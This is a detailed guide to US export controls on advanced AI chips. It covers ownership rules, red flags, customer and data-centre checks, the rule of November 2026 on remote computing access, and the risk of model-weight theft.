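Before September 2025, restrictions on a listed company did not automatically extend to its subsidiaries, so a seller could usually deal with an unlisted subsidiary as a separate company. The Affiliates Rule, which took effect on September 29, 2025, extended those restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned by listed parties. BIS suspended the rule for one year from November 10, 2025, as part of a trade deal in which China suspended its export restrictions on rare earth minerals.

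On November 9, 2026, BIS extended the suspension of the 50% rule through January 10, 2027, the date to which the two governments had extended their trade truce, according to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that BIS left the rule itself unchanged. Unless BIS acts again, the rule returns when the extension ends. A distributor that accepts an order in December 2026 for delivery in March 2027 should check the buyer as if the rule were in force.

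Stakes add up. If one listed company owns 30 percent of the buyer and another owns 20 percent, the rule covers the buyer. It also works through intermediate companies, because a company that is itself covered counts as a restricted owner, with its whole stake. The results can be surprising:

| Listed company's share of a holding company | Holding company's share of the buyer | Listed company's economic share of the buyer | Is the buyer covered? |
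|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | Yes |
| 40% | 100% | 40% | No |

If a restricted party owns 50 percent of a holding company that owns 50 percent of the buyer, the ownership rule covers the holding company, so its full 50 percent stake in the buyer counts. If the restricted party's share of the holding company is below the rule's threshold, none of the holding company's stake counts. A seller who multiplied the percentages in the first case would get 25 percent and wrongly conclude that the rule does not cover the buyer.

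The rule does not apply to US companies, and control without ownership does not trigger it. If listed owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply, even if the owner subject to them has the smaller stake, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). The rule also imposes strict liability. Mondaq's *Ignorance Is Not Bliss* (2026) describes a lack of knowledge as a possible mitigating factor but not a complete defense.

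The rule would add less for AI chips than for other goods, because the headquarters test already covers a Beijing company's subsidiaries even if the parent is not listed. The cases it would add are mostly joint ventures in which several listed parties hold minority stakes, and companies whose listed owners are based outside the D:5 countries and Macau.

The rule also added Red Flag 29 to Supplement No. 3. It applies when a seller knows that a listed party owns part of a foreign company but cannot find out how much. The seller then has to resolve the question, obtain a license or confirm that a license exception is available.

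Law firms disagree about whether this flag still applies during the suspension. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) says it does. But Baker McKenzie's *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of New Affiliates Rule* says BIS stayed every amendment made by the Affiliates Rule, and Crowell & Moring lists Part 732, which contains the flag, among the parts the extension amends. The flag is therefore probably suspended too. A careful seller would still investigate a listed shareholder, because the general duty to resolve red flags never lapsed. The Treasury's own 50 percent rule, which covers companies owned by parties under its blocking sanctions, also remains in force.

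### What the documents prove

The BIS guidance includes a set of best-practice data fields for the customer to fill in and sign. BIS offers them as additions to the forms a company already uses. They cover:

- the customer's name, address, contact details, website, line of business and role in the transaction
- what the customer will do with the goods, and the name and address of the next customer if it will resell them
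- the end user's name and address, if the end user is someone else
- the delivery and installation addresses
- the headquarters of the customer, the end user and their ultimate parents
- the items, with their control-list entries
- a promise to comply with the EAR and pass its requirements on to later buyers
- for a cloud provider, an attestation that it does not give restricted companies access to the chips for training AI models
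- the signer's name, title, telephone number and email address, with a date and signature

The customer supplies almost all the information on the form, so it is useful mainly because the seller can compare it with evidence from elsewhere. The following table shows what each document can establish, if genuine, and what the seller still has to take on trust.

| Document | What it proves | What it merely asserts or leaves open |
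|---|---|---|
| Business license | The company exists and registered on a certain date | That it really does the business it registered for |
| Extract from a company register | Who the registered shareholders are | That they hold the shares for themselves |
| Clean screening result | The name was not on the list that day | That no listed party stands behind it |
| End-user certification | A named person made these statements | Who will use the servers, where and for what |
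| Data center's attestation | The operator accepts the end user as a tenant, if the seller has confirmed the signature with the operator | That the site has enough power and cooling |
| Lease for the hall | The tenant has a right to the space and power stated in it | That the tenant will install these servers there |
| Grid contract and recent electricity bills | How much power the site can draw and how much it already uses | How much of the rest other tenants have reserved |
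| Auditor's report | What the auditor saw and measured on that day | What happens after delivery |

A signed statement has some use even if it is false, because it gives the seller grounds to cancel the contract and gives investigators the name of a person who lied. But a seller that knows of facts contradicting the statement cannot rely on it.

In the end-user certification, the customer also promises not to pass the chips on for military-intelligence use or for weapons of mass destruction. A policy statement that BIS issued the same day explains how these restrictions apply to AI training. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* divides the analysis into two questions. The exporter first asks whether anyone will use the chips to train AI models for a party from a D:5 country, which would be a red flag. It then asks whether, given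 that red flag, it has knowledge that the model will serve a military-intelligence or weapons purpose.

Sellers who still use forms based on the May 2025 text should revise them. The attestation for cloud providers covers only training AI models, while the control introduced in November 2026 applies to large-scale computing access for almost any purpose, including running trained models. A provider could sign the old attestation truthfully and still supply computing power that needs a license.

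For sales without a license, the exporter must now also state in its notice to the recipient that a later switch to restricted remote use will require BIS's authorization, and that the recipient must follow the "Know Your Customer" guidance (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The notice's list of countries should include the five that BIS added in November.

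### Whether the site can run the servers

An operator's statement about power is one of the easiest to check with arithmetic. Nvidia rates its own eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, so the 250 servers in the example need:

250 × 10.2 kW = 2,550 kW, or about 2.6 MW

The building also uses electricity for cooling and loses some in its power equipment. Operators express this overhead as the ratio of the site's total consumption to that of the computing equipment. At a ratio of 1.3, the order requires:

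2.55 MW × 1.3 = 3.3 MW

The ratio varies with the climate and the age of the building. At a ratio of 1.2, the total would be about 3.1 megawatts, and at 1.5 it would be about 3.8. Network switches and storage add to the load, but servers seldom all run at their rated maximum. The estimate can therefore reveal a large shortfall, but it is too rough for a gap of 10 percent to mean much.

Suppose the operator claims to have 5 megawatts for a 3.3-megawatt order, but the distributor asks for the electricity bills and learns that existing tenants already use 2.5 megawatts. Each new server needs about 13.3 kilowatts including overhead, so the remaining 2.5 megawatts would run 188 of them. The other 62 servers, with 496 chips, would have no power. If the operator is waiting for a second grid connection, it can show the contract and the completion date. The distributor could then deliver the first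 188 servers and hold back the rest until the connection is live.

The power available to each rack matters too. Many older halls were designed for 5 to 10 kilowatts per rack, which is too little for even one of these servers at full load. A site can have enough electricity in total and still need new wiring and cooling before it can run the servers ordered.

BIS's 10-megawatt level answers a different concern. In the example, the question is whether the site is too small for the servers. Above 10 megawatts, BIS is concerned that the site is large enough to train AI models for companies in D:5 countries or Macau. BIS does not specify whether the figure includes cooling. This table assumes that it does:

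| H100 chips | Servers | Equipment alone | With cooling (ratio 1.3) | Total TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 758 | 95 | 1.0 MW | 1.3 MW | 12 million |
| 2,000 | 250 | 2.6 MW | 3.3 MW | 31.7 million |
| 6,032 | 754 | 7.7 MW | 10 MW | 95.5 million |

The first row is the threshold of the remote-computing control, and the last is the level at which BIS recommends additional scrutiny. A site can hold about eight times the computing power that triggers the control before it reaches 10 megawatts, or about ten times if the 10-megawatt figure excludes cooling.

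Newer chips widen the gap because they perform more computation per watt. About 42 of Nvidia's eight-chip B200 servers, rated at roughly 14.3 kilowatts each, would reach the control's threshold with a combined rating of only 0.6 megawatts. Sellers would do better to calculate the TPP of the order and any chips already at the site, and keep the 10-megawatt level as a secondary check.

A site visit can show whether the data hall exists and what is in it. The visitor should compare the ratings on the transformers and cooling units with the operator's claims, read the meters, and ask to see the space described in the lease. A seller that sends an auditor instead should choose the auditor itself, because an auditor whom the customer selects and pays has a reason to be lenient.

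If the site has too little power to run the servers, that is strong evidence against the customer's story. Enough power does little to confirm the story, because a diverter with sufficient money can rent a real data hall, pass the inspection and send the servers elsewhere. Some sellers and governments therefore also inspect after delivery.

### Resolving a red flag

To resolve a red flag, the seller needs an explanation and a good reason to believe it. A useful test is whether a diverter could have given the same answer just as easily. If the seller asks who owns the customer and receives a letter stating that "no Chinese party is involved", the red flag remains, because a front company would send the same letter. A register extract and audited accounts that both name a Danish pension fund would be much harder for a front company to produce.

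The customer's answer must also address the fact that raised the concern. For example, a customer that cannot explain why its site has too little power for the chips may respond with bank references. Even if genuine, these don't show how the site would run the chips.

BIS sets no standard of proof for checking a buyer. Hughes Hubbard (2025) notes that BIS's May 2025 documents all rely on the part of the "knowledge" definition that covers "an awareness of a high probability" of a violation, and expects BIS to base future enforcement on it. A seller should therefore ask how its file would look to someone who already knew that the servers had gone to China. This is a harsh test, but an investigator would review the file with that knowledge.

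A salesperson who earns a commission on a $70 million order should not decide whether a buyer's explanation is adequate. The company can give that decision to a compliance officer and set its order system to block shipment until the officer releases the order in writing.

### When the explanation is not good enough

If the red flag remains, the seller can refuse the order. Refusal is always lawful under the EAR and is the quickest way to avoid a violation. But it may not stop the diversion, since the customer can take the order to another distributor unaware of the first one's questions. A seller that refuses can also report the order to BIS's Office of Export Enforcement, which may recognize the address or telephone number from other reports.

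Applying for a license leaves the decision to BIS. The application must include the troubling facts, and a license covers only the transaction described in the application, so a seller cannot rely on a license obtained with a story it does not believe. Applying also does not remove the need for due diligence. For example, the conditions of the January 2026 policy for chips to China include "rigorous" customer checks by the ultimate consignee to prevent unauthorized remote access (Federal Register, 2026).

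The seller can also ask BIS for an advisory opinion, which the EAR direct it to issue within 30 days. An opinion is most useful on questions of law, such as how BIS applies the loose term "headquartered" to a particular company. It is less useful when the seller doubts the facts, because BIS bases its opinion on the facts in the request.

A seller can make a voluntary self-disclosure when it believes a violation has already occurred. If the distributor had delivered 100 servers before it discovered the hidden owner, it could notify the Office of Export Enforcement, investigate, and send a full account, normally within 180 days. Under BIS's penalty guidelines, disclosure earns substantial credit, and a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation is an aggravating factor. Meanwhile, the remaining 150 servers must stay in the warehouse. The distributor needs BIS's permission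 to service the 100 it delivered, because the EAR prohibit dealing in an item with knowledge that it was exported unlawfully.

A company that discloses a violation to BIS admits to it without any promise of leniency, pays legal fees, and risks BIS finding other violations. It should therefore take legal advice first, but do so quickly, because credit generally depends on coming forward before the government learns of the violation from someone else.

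### What to keep, and for how long

Exporters must keep their records for at least five years, as Mondaq notes in a commentary on BIS's May 2026 guidance. The five years run from the end of the transaction, or from any later reexport or diversion the seller knows of. A distributor that learns in 2029 that a customer moved its servers abroad may have to keep a 2026 file until 2034.

The file should contain the dated screening results, the ownership chart with its percentages, the signed statements, the power calculation, and the seller's questions with the answers it received. The National Law Review also recommends preserving the reasoning behind screening decisions. A note like "virtual office explained, staff work at the data center, confirmed by video call with two engineers" will be more useful in four years than a ticked box. Files on refused orders are also worth keeping, in case the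 same people return under another company name.

To show under the November 2026 rule that they had no knowledge of a prohibited use, exporters have to keep records of what the foreign data center told them about its customer checks, according to the National Law Review. Some companies worry that a detailed file will give investigators evidence against them, and it can if it shows that they shipped despite an unanswered red flag.

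### Distributors, resellers and the limits of a contract

A server maker that sells through distributors may never speak to the end user, so it asks the distributor to agree by contract to do the checks. BIS recommends that every customer promise to "flow down" the EAR's requirements, meaning that the customer puts the same obligations into contracts with its own customers, who then do the same with theirs.

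Beyond a general promise to obey export law, a useful clause requires the distributor to identify the end user before each shipment, collect the end-user certification and send a copy up the supply chain, and report any later move of the servers. The National Law Review suggests reviewing contracts for statements about ownership, notice of a change of control, and a right to hold or cancel shipments. Without that last right, a seller that discovers a problem the day before delivery could have to choose between breaching its contract and breaking the law.

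The chain of checks can break at several points, including when a distributor buys for stock. A distributor that buys 500 servers for its warehouse cannot name an end user because it doesn't have one yet, so the manufacturer has to trust it to carry out the checks later. The manufacturer can reduce the risk by requiring approval for each release from the warehouse, but distributors often resist because their customer list is their main commercial asset and the manufacturer might start selling to those customers directly.

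Another weak point is that a contract binds only the companies that sign it. If a manufacturer sells to a distributor, which sells to a reseller, which sells to a cloud company, the manufacturer usually has no right to inspect the cloud company's data center. It can only press the distributor to press the reseller. The same problem arises in finding out who uses the computing power. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that suppliers and operators may now need to know about their customers' customers, and that existing contracts for computing capacity may not give them the right to that information.

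Contracts also lose their force when the machines change owners unexpectedly. A liquidator who sells a bankrupt cloud company's servers may not know that the original contract restricted resale, and the buyer at the auction never agreed to that restriction. But Morrison Foerster notes that the remote-computing control applies to a later change of use even if the current holder had no part in the original sale. BIS can therefore act against the new owner, while the manufacturer may have no claim against that owner and may not know who it is.

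Each company in the supply chain can rely too heavily on the one below it. The reseller collects a certification from the end user, and the distributor and manufacturer file copies. All three then hold the same unverified statement, and each may believe that another checked it. The contract should name the company that has to verify the end user's ownership and the site, and require it to pass on the register extracts and the audit report with the signed form.

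## Screening the customers of clouds and data centers

A data center can pass every check before shipment, keep every server at the promised location, and still rent the machines to a restricted company a week after they arrive. Catching this requires checking the data center's customers. The November 2026 rule divides that work between the chip seller and the data center.

### Why renting escaped the older rules

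In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity in this way is not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale quotes BIS's reasoning that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

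BIS treated hosted software similarly. If a foreign customer used a program on an American company's server, BIS did not consider this an export as long as the customer could not download the program and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

These opinions became much more important after October 2022, when a company in Shanghai could no longer buy an H100 without a license but could apparently rent one in Malaysia. National Law Review links such rentals to the rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the top importers of AI chips, but says smugglers probably took some of the chips too. Import figures don't distinguish chips for rental from smuggled ones, and American cloud companies were also building in the region.

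### The May 2025 policy statement

BIS first addressed rentals without changing its regulations. On May 13, 2025, the day it published the eleven red flags, it also issued the *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025). The statement concerns the training of AI models for parties headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. It lists three activities that may require a license:

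- exporting, reexporting or transferring advanced AI chips to a party such as a foreign cloud provider, with knowledge that the provider will use them to train models for those parties
- changing the end use or end user of chips that a cloud provider already has, with knowledge that the new user will train models for those parties
- providing support or services as a "U.S. person", with knowledge that the work will or may assist such training

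The third activity can take place without any transfer of chips. For example, an American engineer could need a license to tune a training run in a Malaysian data center for a Chinese client.

A license requirement arises only if the party also has knowledge that the model will serve a military-intelligence or weapons-of-mass-destruction purpose. A cloud provider that helps a Hangzhou retailer train a shopping assistant would normally have no such knowledge. Even with a more worrying customer, the provider can seldom tell what the customer will later do with a general-purpose model.

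BIS also warned that it may add foreign parties to the Entity List, one of its restricted-party lists, for training models that could support those purposes, even if the parties have not violated the EAR. This may be the more serious threat to a foreign cloud company that depends on American chips.

The underlying controls have no minimum computing power, so they still matter for rentals too small to fall under the November 2026 rule.

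### What § 744.24 covers

The new § 744.24 of the EAR removes the need for a military or weapons purpose. A supplier needs a license if it has knowledge that its chips are destined for a foreign data center that gives or will give restricted companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. BIS reviews applications case by case, and no license exceptions are available unless it provides otherwise.

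BIS can also send a supplier what WilmerHale calls an "is informed" letter, which notifies it that it needs a license for particular items and customers. After receiving one, the supplier can no longer argue that it did not know of the risk.

Law firms disagree about which customers the rule restricts. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) includes companies owned or controlled from D:5 countries, wherever their headquarters are. BIS's summary and the other law firms treat such ownership only as something to investigate, which seems the better reading. Under that reading, a 30 percent Chinese shareholder would not by itself make a Singapore company restricted. According to National Law Review, BIS added the ownership checks to stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

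#### The customer's customer

The control also covers indirect access. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer identifies three situations in which the control can apply to a data center whose customer is unrestricted: the customer trains a model for a restricted company, takes part in the training, or merely provides a model to that company.

The last of these could affect a great deal of ordinary business. Suppose a Japanese software firm rents 1,000 H100s in Osaka, develops a language model and licenses it to a bank in Shanghai. The bank never accesses the data center, but the firm is providing a model to a restricted company. If the bank is one of fifty licensees, it is unclear how many of the 1,000 chips count toward the threshold. The data center would also have trouble learning of the license, because the software firm has no reason to mention its customers when it rents servers.

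#### Linked data centers

The threshold applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones. If a cloud company rents 400 H100s to the same Chinese customer in each of two linked data centers, one in Johor and one in Osaka, the total is about 12.7 million TPP. That is above the threshold, although neither data center exceeds it alone.

The link can be digital, so the buildings need no dedicated cable between them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer and Morrison Foerster describe facilities that share resources, balance workloads *and* replicate data. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) uses "or" instead of "and". The difference matters to an operator whose two sites only back up each other's data. Such an operator should check the definition in § 744.24(d)(2) itself and record how it decided which sites to count together.

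#### Changes after delivery

An operator that lawfully imported its chips may still need a license to change who uses them. Suppose a data center in Jakarta rents all 1,200 of its H100s to Indonesian companies. If it wants to rent 800 of them to a company in Shenzhen instead, it needs a license first, because BIS regards the change of use as an in-country transfer.

Operators therefore need to keep a running total of the TPP that restricted companies use at each site. If those companies already use 700 H100s at a site, their combined TPP is about 11.1 million. A new restricted customer that wants only 64 more would raise the total to about 12.1 million.

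According to Jones Day, the supplier must also state in its notice to the recipient that the party using or transferring the chips for the restricted purpose must obtain the license. An operator that received the notice will find it hard to tell BIS later that it didn't know the rule.

Operators cannot avoid the control by buying foreign-made servers that contain American chips. The EAR's *de minimis* provisions ordinarily exempt some foreign products with little controlled American content, but Morrison Foerster notes that reexporters and transferors cannot use these provisions if they know of a prohibited use.

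#### The exception for recommender systems

Computing that serves only a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that chooses which products a shopping site displays, does not need a license. BIS considers these systems less of a threat to national security. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, according to the definition WilmerHale quotes. A system that generates new content does not qualify.

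A Chinese video app could therefore rent chips to decide which clips to show its users, but not to write captions for the clips. Since the same chips can do both jobs, the provider has to monitor how the customer uses them throughout the rental.

Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) notes that anyone who uses the exception must report doing so to BIS. BIS links to the filing instructions from its home page, *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*, and warns that the instructions may change.

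#### Services that began before the rule

A data center that was already providing significant computing power to restricted companies must obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that a pending application is not enough. The schedule is tight because the EAR generally allow the government up to 90 days to decide an application, and some delays do not count toward that limit.

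BIS says operators without a license will "face future export restrictions", but the legal basis is uncertain. Section 744.24 controls exports, reexports and transfers, and if a customer in Beijing has rented the same 1,000 H100s since 2025, it is hard to identify a new transfer in February 2027. WilmerHale also notes that the rule does not specify which prohibition the license would lift. BIS could still refuse future shipments to the operator, which would severely penalize a company that plans to expand.

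Hardware already on its way when the rule appeared has a separate grace period. Qualifying shipments can proceed under the old rules if they arrive within 30 days.

### How much computing reaches the threshold

The figure of 758 H100s comes from dividing the threshold by one chip's TPP, and the same division gives the number of B200s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96, so 758 H100s exceed it

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333.3, so 334 B200s exceed it

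National Law Review gives approximate figures for other hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Four or five racks are a small order for a large cloud company, but they can train a large AI model. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that the final training run for its V3 model in 2024 took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, not counting earlier experiments. H800s calculate about as fast as H100s. At that rate, 758 chips would need about 3,700 hours, or five months, for the same run. A restricted company could therefore train a model of that size while staying just below the threshold.

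TPP measures speed, so the threshold doesn't depend on how long the customer uses the chips. A customer that uses 800 H100s for a weekend has access to more TPP than one that uses 700 for a year, although the second does far more computing.

The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive chips totaling 26.9 million TPP a year without a license. The new threshold in § 744.24 is less than half of that, but it counts the computing power that restricted companies can use rather than the chips shipped to a customer.

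The 10-megawatt level in the May 2025 guidance concerns the size of the site. The guidance calls for closer scrutiny of a 50-megawatt data center that serves only Japanese hospitals, but § 744.24 doesn't require a license for it. A seller can estimate a site's size from its power supply, but it has to know the tenants to apply § 744.24.

It is also unclear, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, whether an operator must add up the use of separate restricted customers. If three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s, each has access to about 4.7 million TPP, but together they have 14.2 million. Until BIS clarifies this, the safer course is to add up their use, since the rule refers to access by "companies".

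### When a data center will not identify its customers

When a data center cannot or will not explain how it checks its customers, BIS can now presume knowledge on the supplier's part, and the supplier has to explain why it thought the sale was lawful. Under the older guidance, BIS had to infer knowledge from the facts in the supplier's file. An empty file might have been evidence of carelessness, but not of what the supplier believed.

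The presumption concerns the supplier's state of mind, so it does not prove that restricted companies used the chips. The supplier can also resolve the red flag with evidence from other sources. For example, a small data center in Chile might refuse to discuss its customers, citing confidentiality. If an independent audit shows that the data center will have only 400 H100s in total, with no linked sites, it cannot provide more than about 6.3 million TPP to anyone. The supplier still has to consider the headquarters test, but it has a good argument under § 744.24.

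It is less clear how much detail a supplier needs from a willing data center. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer emphasizes the data center's screening practices and procedures, while National Law Review says the supplier must collect the actual screening and be able to give it to BIS. Jones Day says suppliers must ask whether any of the data center's customers are restricted. A written procedure alone therefore seems insufficient. A supplier should at least ask how many restricted customers the data center has and how much computing power they can use, then check a few customer files or have an auditor check them.

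### What a provider can check

Data center operators differ in how much they know about their users. A cloud provider owns the servers and bills customers for their use. A hosting company may supply only space, power and cooling to tenants that bring their own servers. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2025) notes that hosts may have assumed that export controls did not apply to them. It advises them to find out which chips they house, who owns them, and who uses them and for what purpose, including any sub-tenants.

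An email address and a working credit card prove very little about a customer's identity, so a provider should start by running the same register and screening checks on a business account as on an order for hardware. The provider should also confirm that the person opening the account works for the company, since anyone can copy a real company's details from a public register.

The ownership checks are the same as for a server buyer, but a rental can continue for years after the first check. A Singapore startup may have independent owners when it signs and a parent company in Shenzhen eighteen months later. The contract should require the customer to report a change of ownership or headquarters, and the provider should check again at each renewal and before any large increase in capacity.

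Payment deserves more attention in a rental than in a hardware sale, because a rental has no delivery address for the provider to check against the customer's story. As in a hardware sale, payment from an unrelated company needs an explanation. But payment from the expected company proves little, since a restricted company can give a subsidiary the money in advance.

At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, 758 H100s cost about $1.4 million a month. Few customers spend that much, so a provider can have an employee review every large account without delaying students and small businesses. But it cannot ignore small accounts, because if BIS counts restricted customers together, 200 of them with four chips each would exceed the threshold. For these accounts, it may only be practical to ask where the company and its ultimate parent are headquartered and run automated checks on the answers.

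Resellers are harder to screen. If a reseller reserves 1,000 H100s and rents them out in small blocks, the provider sees only one customer and one payment. The provider should require the reseller to collect the same information about its own customers, obtain consent before allowing further resale, and report any restricted company that joins. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the customers' own terms of service may also need changes.

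Like hardware distributors, resellers often want to keep their customer lists secret. As a compromise, a reseller can report only totals, such as "restricted companies use 220 of our 1,000 chips", and let an independent auditor check them against the customer files. The provider gets the figure it needs for the threshold without learning any names. To investigate a suspicious customer, the provider would still need the customer's name, so the contract should specify when the auditor may disclose names.

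### What usage patterns can show

A provider can learn a good deal about a customer's work without reading its files. The billing system records how many chips the customer reserved and for how long. That is enough for a rough estimate of the largest model it could have trained:

operations = chips × operations per second × share of that speed achieved × seconds

Suppose a customer reserves 512 H100s for 60 days. A well-run training job might achieve 40 percent of the chip's 16-bit speed:

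512 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 × 5,184,000 ≈ 1.05 × 10²⁴ operations

By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes six operations per parameter (a learned number) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. The reservation would therefore be enough to train a model with 70 billion parameters on about 2.5 trillion tokens. A customer that says it needs the chips to adapt a small model to its own documents should be able to explain why it needs so many.

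Network traffic and power use can help show what kind of work the chips are doing. In a large training run, the chips work in step on one model and constantly exchange results, so traffic between servers is heavy and the load is steady day and night. The job also saves large copies of the model at intervals. When a finished model answers questions from the public, the servers usually work in smaller groups, and the load rises and falls with users' daily activity.

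These signs are not conclusive. A climate simulation also makes many chips work in step, and a finished model processing a large archive can produce a steady load for weeks. Some modern training methods have the model generate answers for much of the time, which looks more like ordinary use. A customer may also accept slower training to make a run less obvious.

Usage data are even weaker evidence of who benefits from the work. A model trained for a company in Beijing produces the same load as one trained for a company in Toronto. Login times do not help much in Southeast Asia, because Singapore and Kuala Lumpur are in the same time zone as Beijing. A login from an internet address in China is a useful lead, but it can come from an employee on a business trip, and a user in China can connect through another country.

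Monitoring is most useful for testing what the customer has told the provider. If a customer claims to run a chatbot for Indonesian hospitals, the provider would expect more traffic during the Indonesian day. Two months of constant load with almost no outside traffic would not fit that claim, and the provider should ask about it. The provider does not need to distinguish training from other work when applying the 12-million threshold, because the control covers both.

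### Privacy and customers of American clouds

Section 744.24 does not cover data centers inside the United States. According to National Law Review, chips installed there have never been exported, and the EAR define an in-country transfer as a change within a foreign country. The rule therefore does not apply to a restricted company that rents chips in Oregon. Other restrictions may apply, including the controls on support by US persons that BIS described in May 2025.

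The Commerce Department had proposed a different approach to American clouds in January 2024. US providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) would have had to verify whether each customer was American or foreign and keep identifying information about the foreign ones. They would also have had to report transactions that could let a foreign customer train a large AI model that could be used for malicious cyber activity.

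The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, supported the rule's aim but objected to much of its method. CDT's *Department of Commerce "Know Your AI Customer Rule" Must Protect Privacy* describes the records that providers would have had to keep for long periods and hand over on demand, including names, email addresses, payment details, telephone numbers, and the internet address and time of every access.

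CDT argued that this conflicted with the Stored Communications Act, which bars providers from giving the government certain customer information without a subpoena or other legal process. CDT also warned that it might conflict with the European Union's data protection law. American customers would also have lost some privacy, because a provider cannot confirm that a customer is American without asking for proof.

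In January 2025 President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, on which Commerce had based the reports about AI training. The identification requirement rested on an older order from January 2021, so the revocation did not remove its basis. A proposed rule does not bind anyone until Commerce makes it final, so an American provider should check the Federal Register for a final version before designing its procedures around the 2024 text.

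The privacy objection also applies to monitoring usage. A record of when a company reserved 5,000 chips, and for how long, can reveal that it is about to release a new model, and some of the largest cloud providers develop competing models. These providers can limit the harm by keeping usage records away from their own AI teams, storing only totals where those are enough, and examining an account more closely only after a specific warning sign. For § 744.24, a provider mainly needs to know which customers are restricted and how many chips they can use, and does not need their prompts or training data.

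### Whether BIS has authority over rentals

BIS maintains that the headquarters test of 2023 already covered rentals in which a restricted company uses more than half of a data center's computing power. That test and § 744.24 can give different answers, and a supplier has to consider both. In these invented examples, one Hangzhou company rents H100s from a single data center outside China:

| Chips at the data center | Chips the company uses | Share of the total | TPP available to it | License under the headquarters test, as BIS reads it? | License under § 744.24? |
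|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 300 | 75% | 4.7 million | Yes | No |
| 2,000 | 700 | 35% | 11.1 million | No | No |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 15.8 million | No | Yes |

As the first row shows, a small operator cannot rely on the 12-million threshold alone, because a data center built for a single Chinese tenant may need a license no matter how few chips it has.

There are two reasons to doubt BIS's account of the past besides its old advice on computing capacity. First, National Law Review points out that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention remote use. Second, the May 2025 policy statement is hard to reconcile with BIS's position. In it, BIS told suppliers that they might need a license to equip a cloud provider that trains models for Chinese companies if they knew of a military-intelligence or weapons purpose. If the headquarters test had already covered every data center with a majority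 Chinese user, that purpose would not have mattered for those sites, but the statement did not say so.

BIS can reply that the old opinions were about the service, while the headquarters test is about the shipment of chips. A supplier that delivers servers to a hall built for one Chinese company could reasonably be said to supply them "for" that company, even if a local firm holds title. This argument is strongest when the supplier knew about the tenant before shipping the servers.

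Companies with older contracts must decide whether to follow BIS's advice to report themselves. A company that reports may be admitting to something that was lawful at the time, but one that doesn't loses the credit for disclosure if BIS's interpretation is upheld.

BIS's legal authority to impose the new control is also in dispute. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the Export Control Reform Act to remote access through cloud services. WilmerHale sees this as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new statute. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they already have.

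BIS has tried to stay within its existing powers by regulating the chips and treating a new use of them as a transfer. The EAR's definition of an in-country transfer partly supports this approach. The approach is strongest when a supplier ships chips for a known restricted customer. It is weaker when the operator, building and servers stay the same and only the customer renting the servers changes, because the control then comes close to regulating the service itself.

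The Remote Access Security Act would have removed much of this doubt, but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. The courts are also unlikely to settle the question quickly, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's actions from the usual form of judicial review for federal rules. For now, operators have to treat § 744.24 as binding.

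## Warning signs for model weights

A customer who rents chips to train an AI model leaves with a file containing the model's weights, and anyone with a copy of that file can run the model on other chips. The November 2026 rule limits how much computing power a data center can supply to restricted companies, but BIS no longer has a control specifically for model weights. The EAR contained one for 22 months, though nobody ever had to comply with it.

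### How weights differ from chips

A thief can make an identical copy of a model's weights, leaving the original in place, and send the copy across a border over an ordinary network connection. A stolen server, by contrast, leaves an empty space in a rack and has to be shipped, usually with a forwarder and a customs declaration. In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS argued that after even one diversion it would be difficult to stop the weights from spreading around the world.

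In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers whose applications it had approved. About a week later, someone posted the weights on a public forum, and anyone could then download them without Meta's approval.

Stolen weights need only a few chips to run. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte (1,000 gigabytes). Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a single eight-chip server, with 1,128 gigabytes, can hold the whole model. Training that model could take thousands of chips and several months. Someone who steals the weights therefore needs far fewer chips and avoids most of the checks that chip sellers carry out.

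The weights are also the hardest part of a model for outsiders to reproduce. Developers often publish a model's general design, or competitors work it out. BIS added that a person with the weights can more easily remove the safeguards that stop a chatbot from helping with, for example, a chemical weapon.

### Entry 4E091

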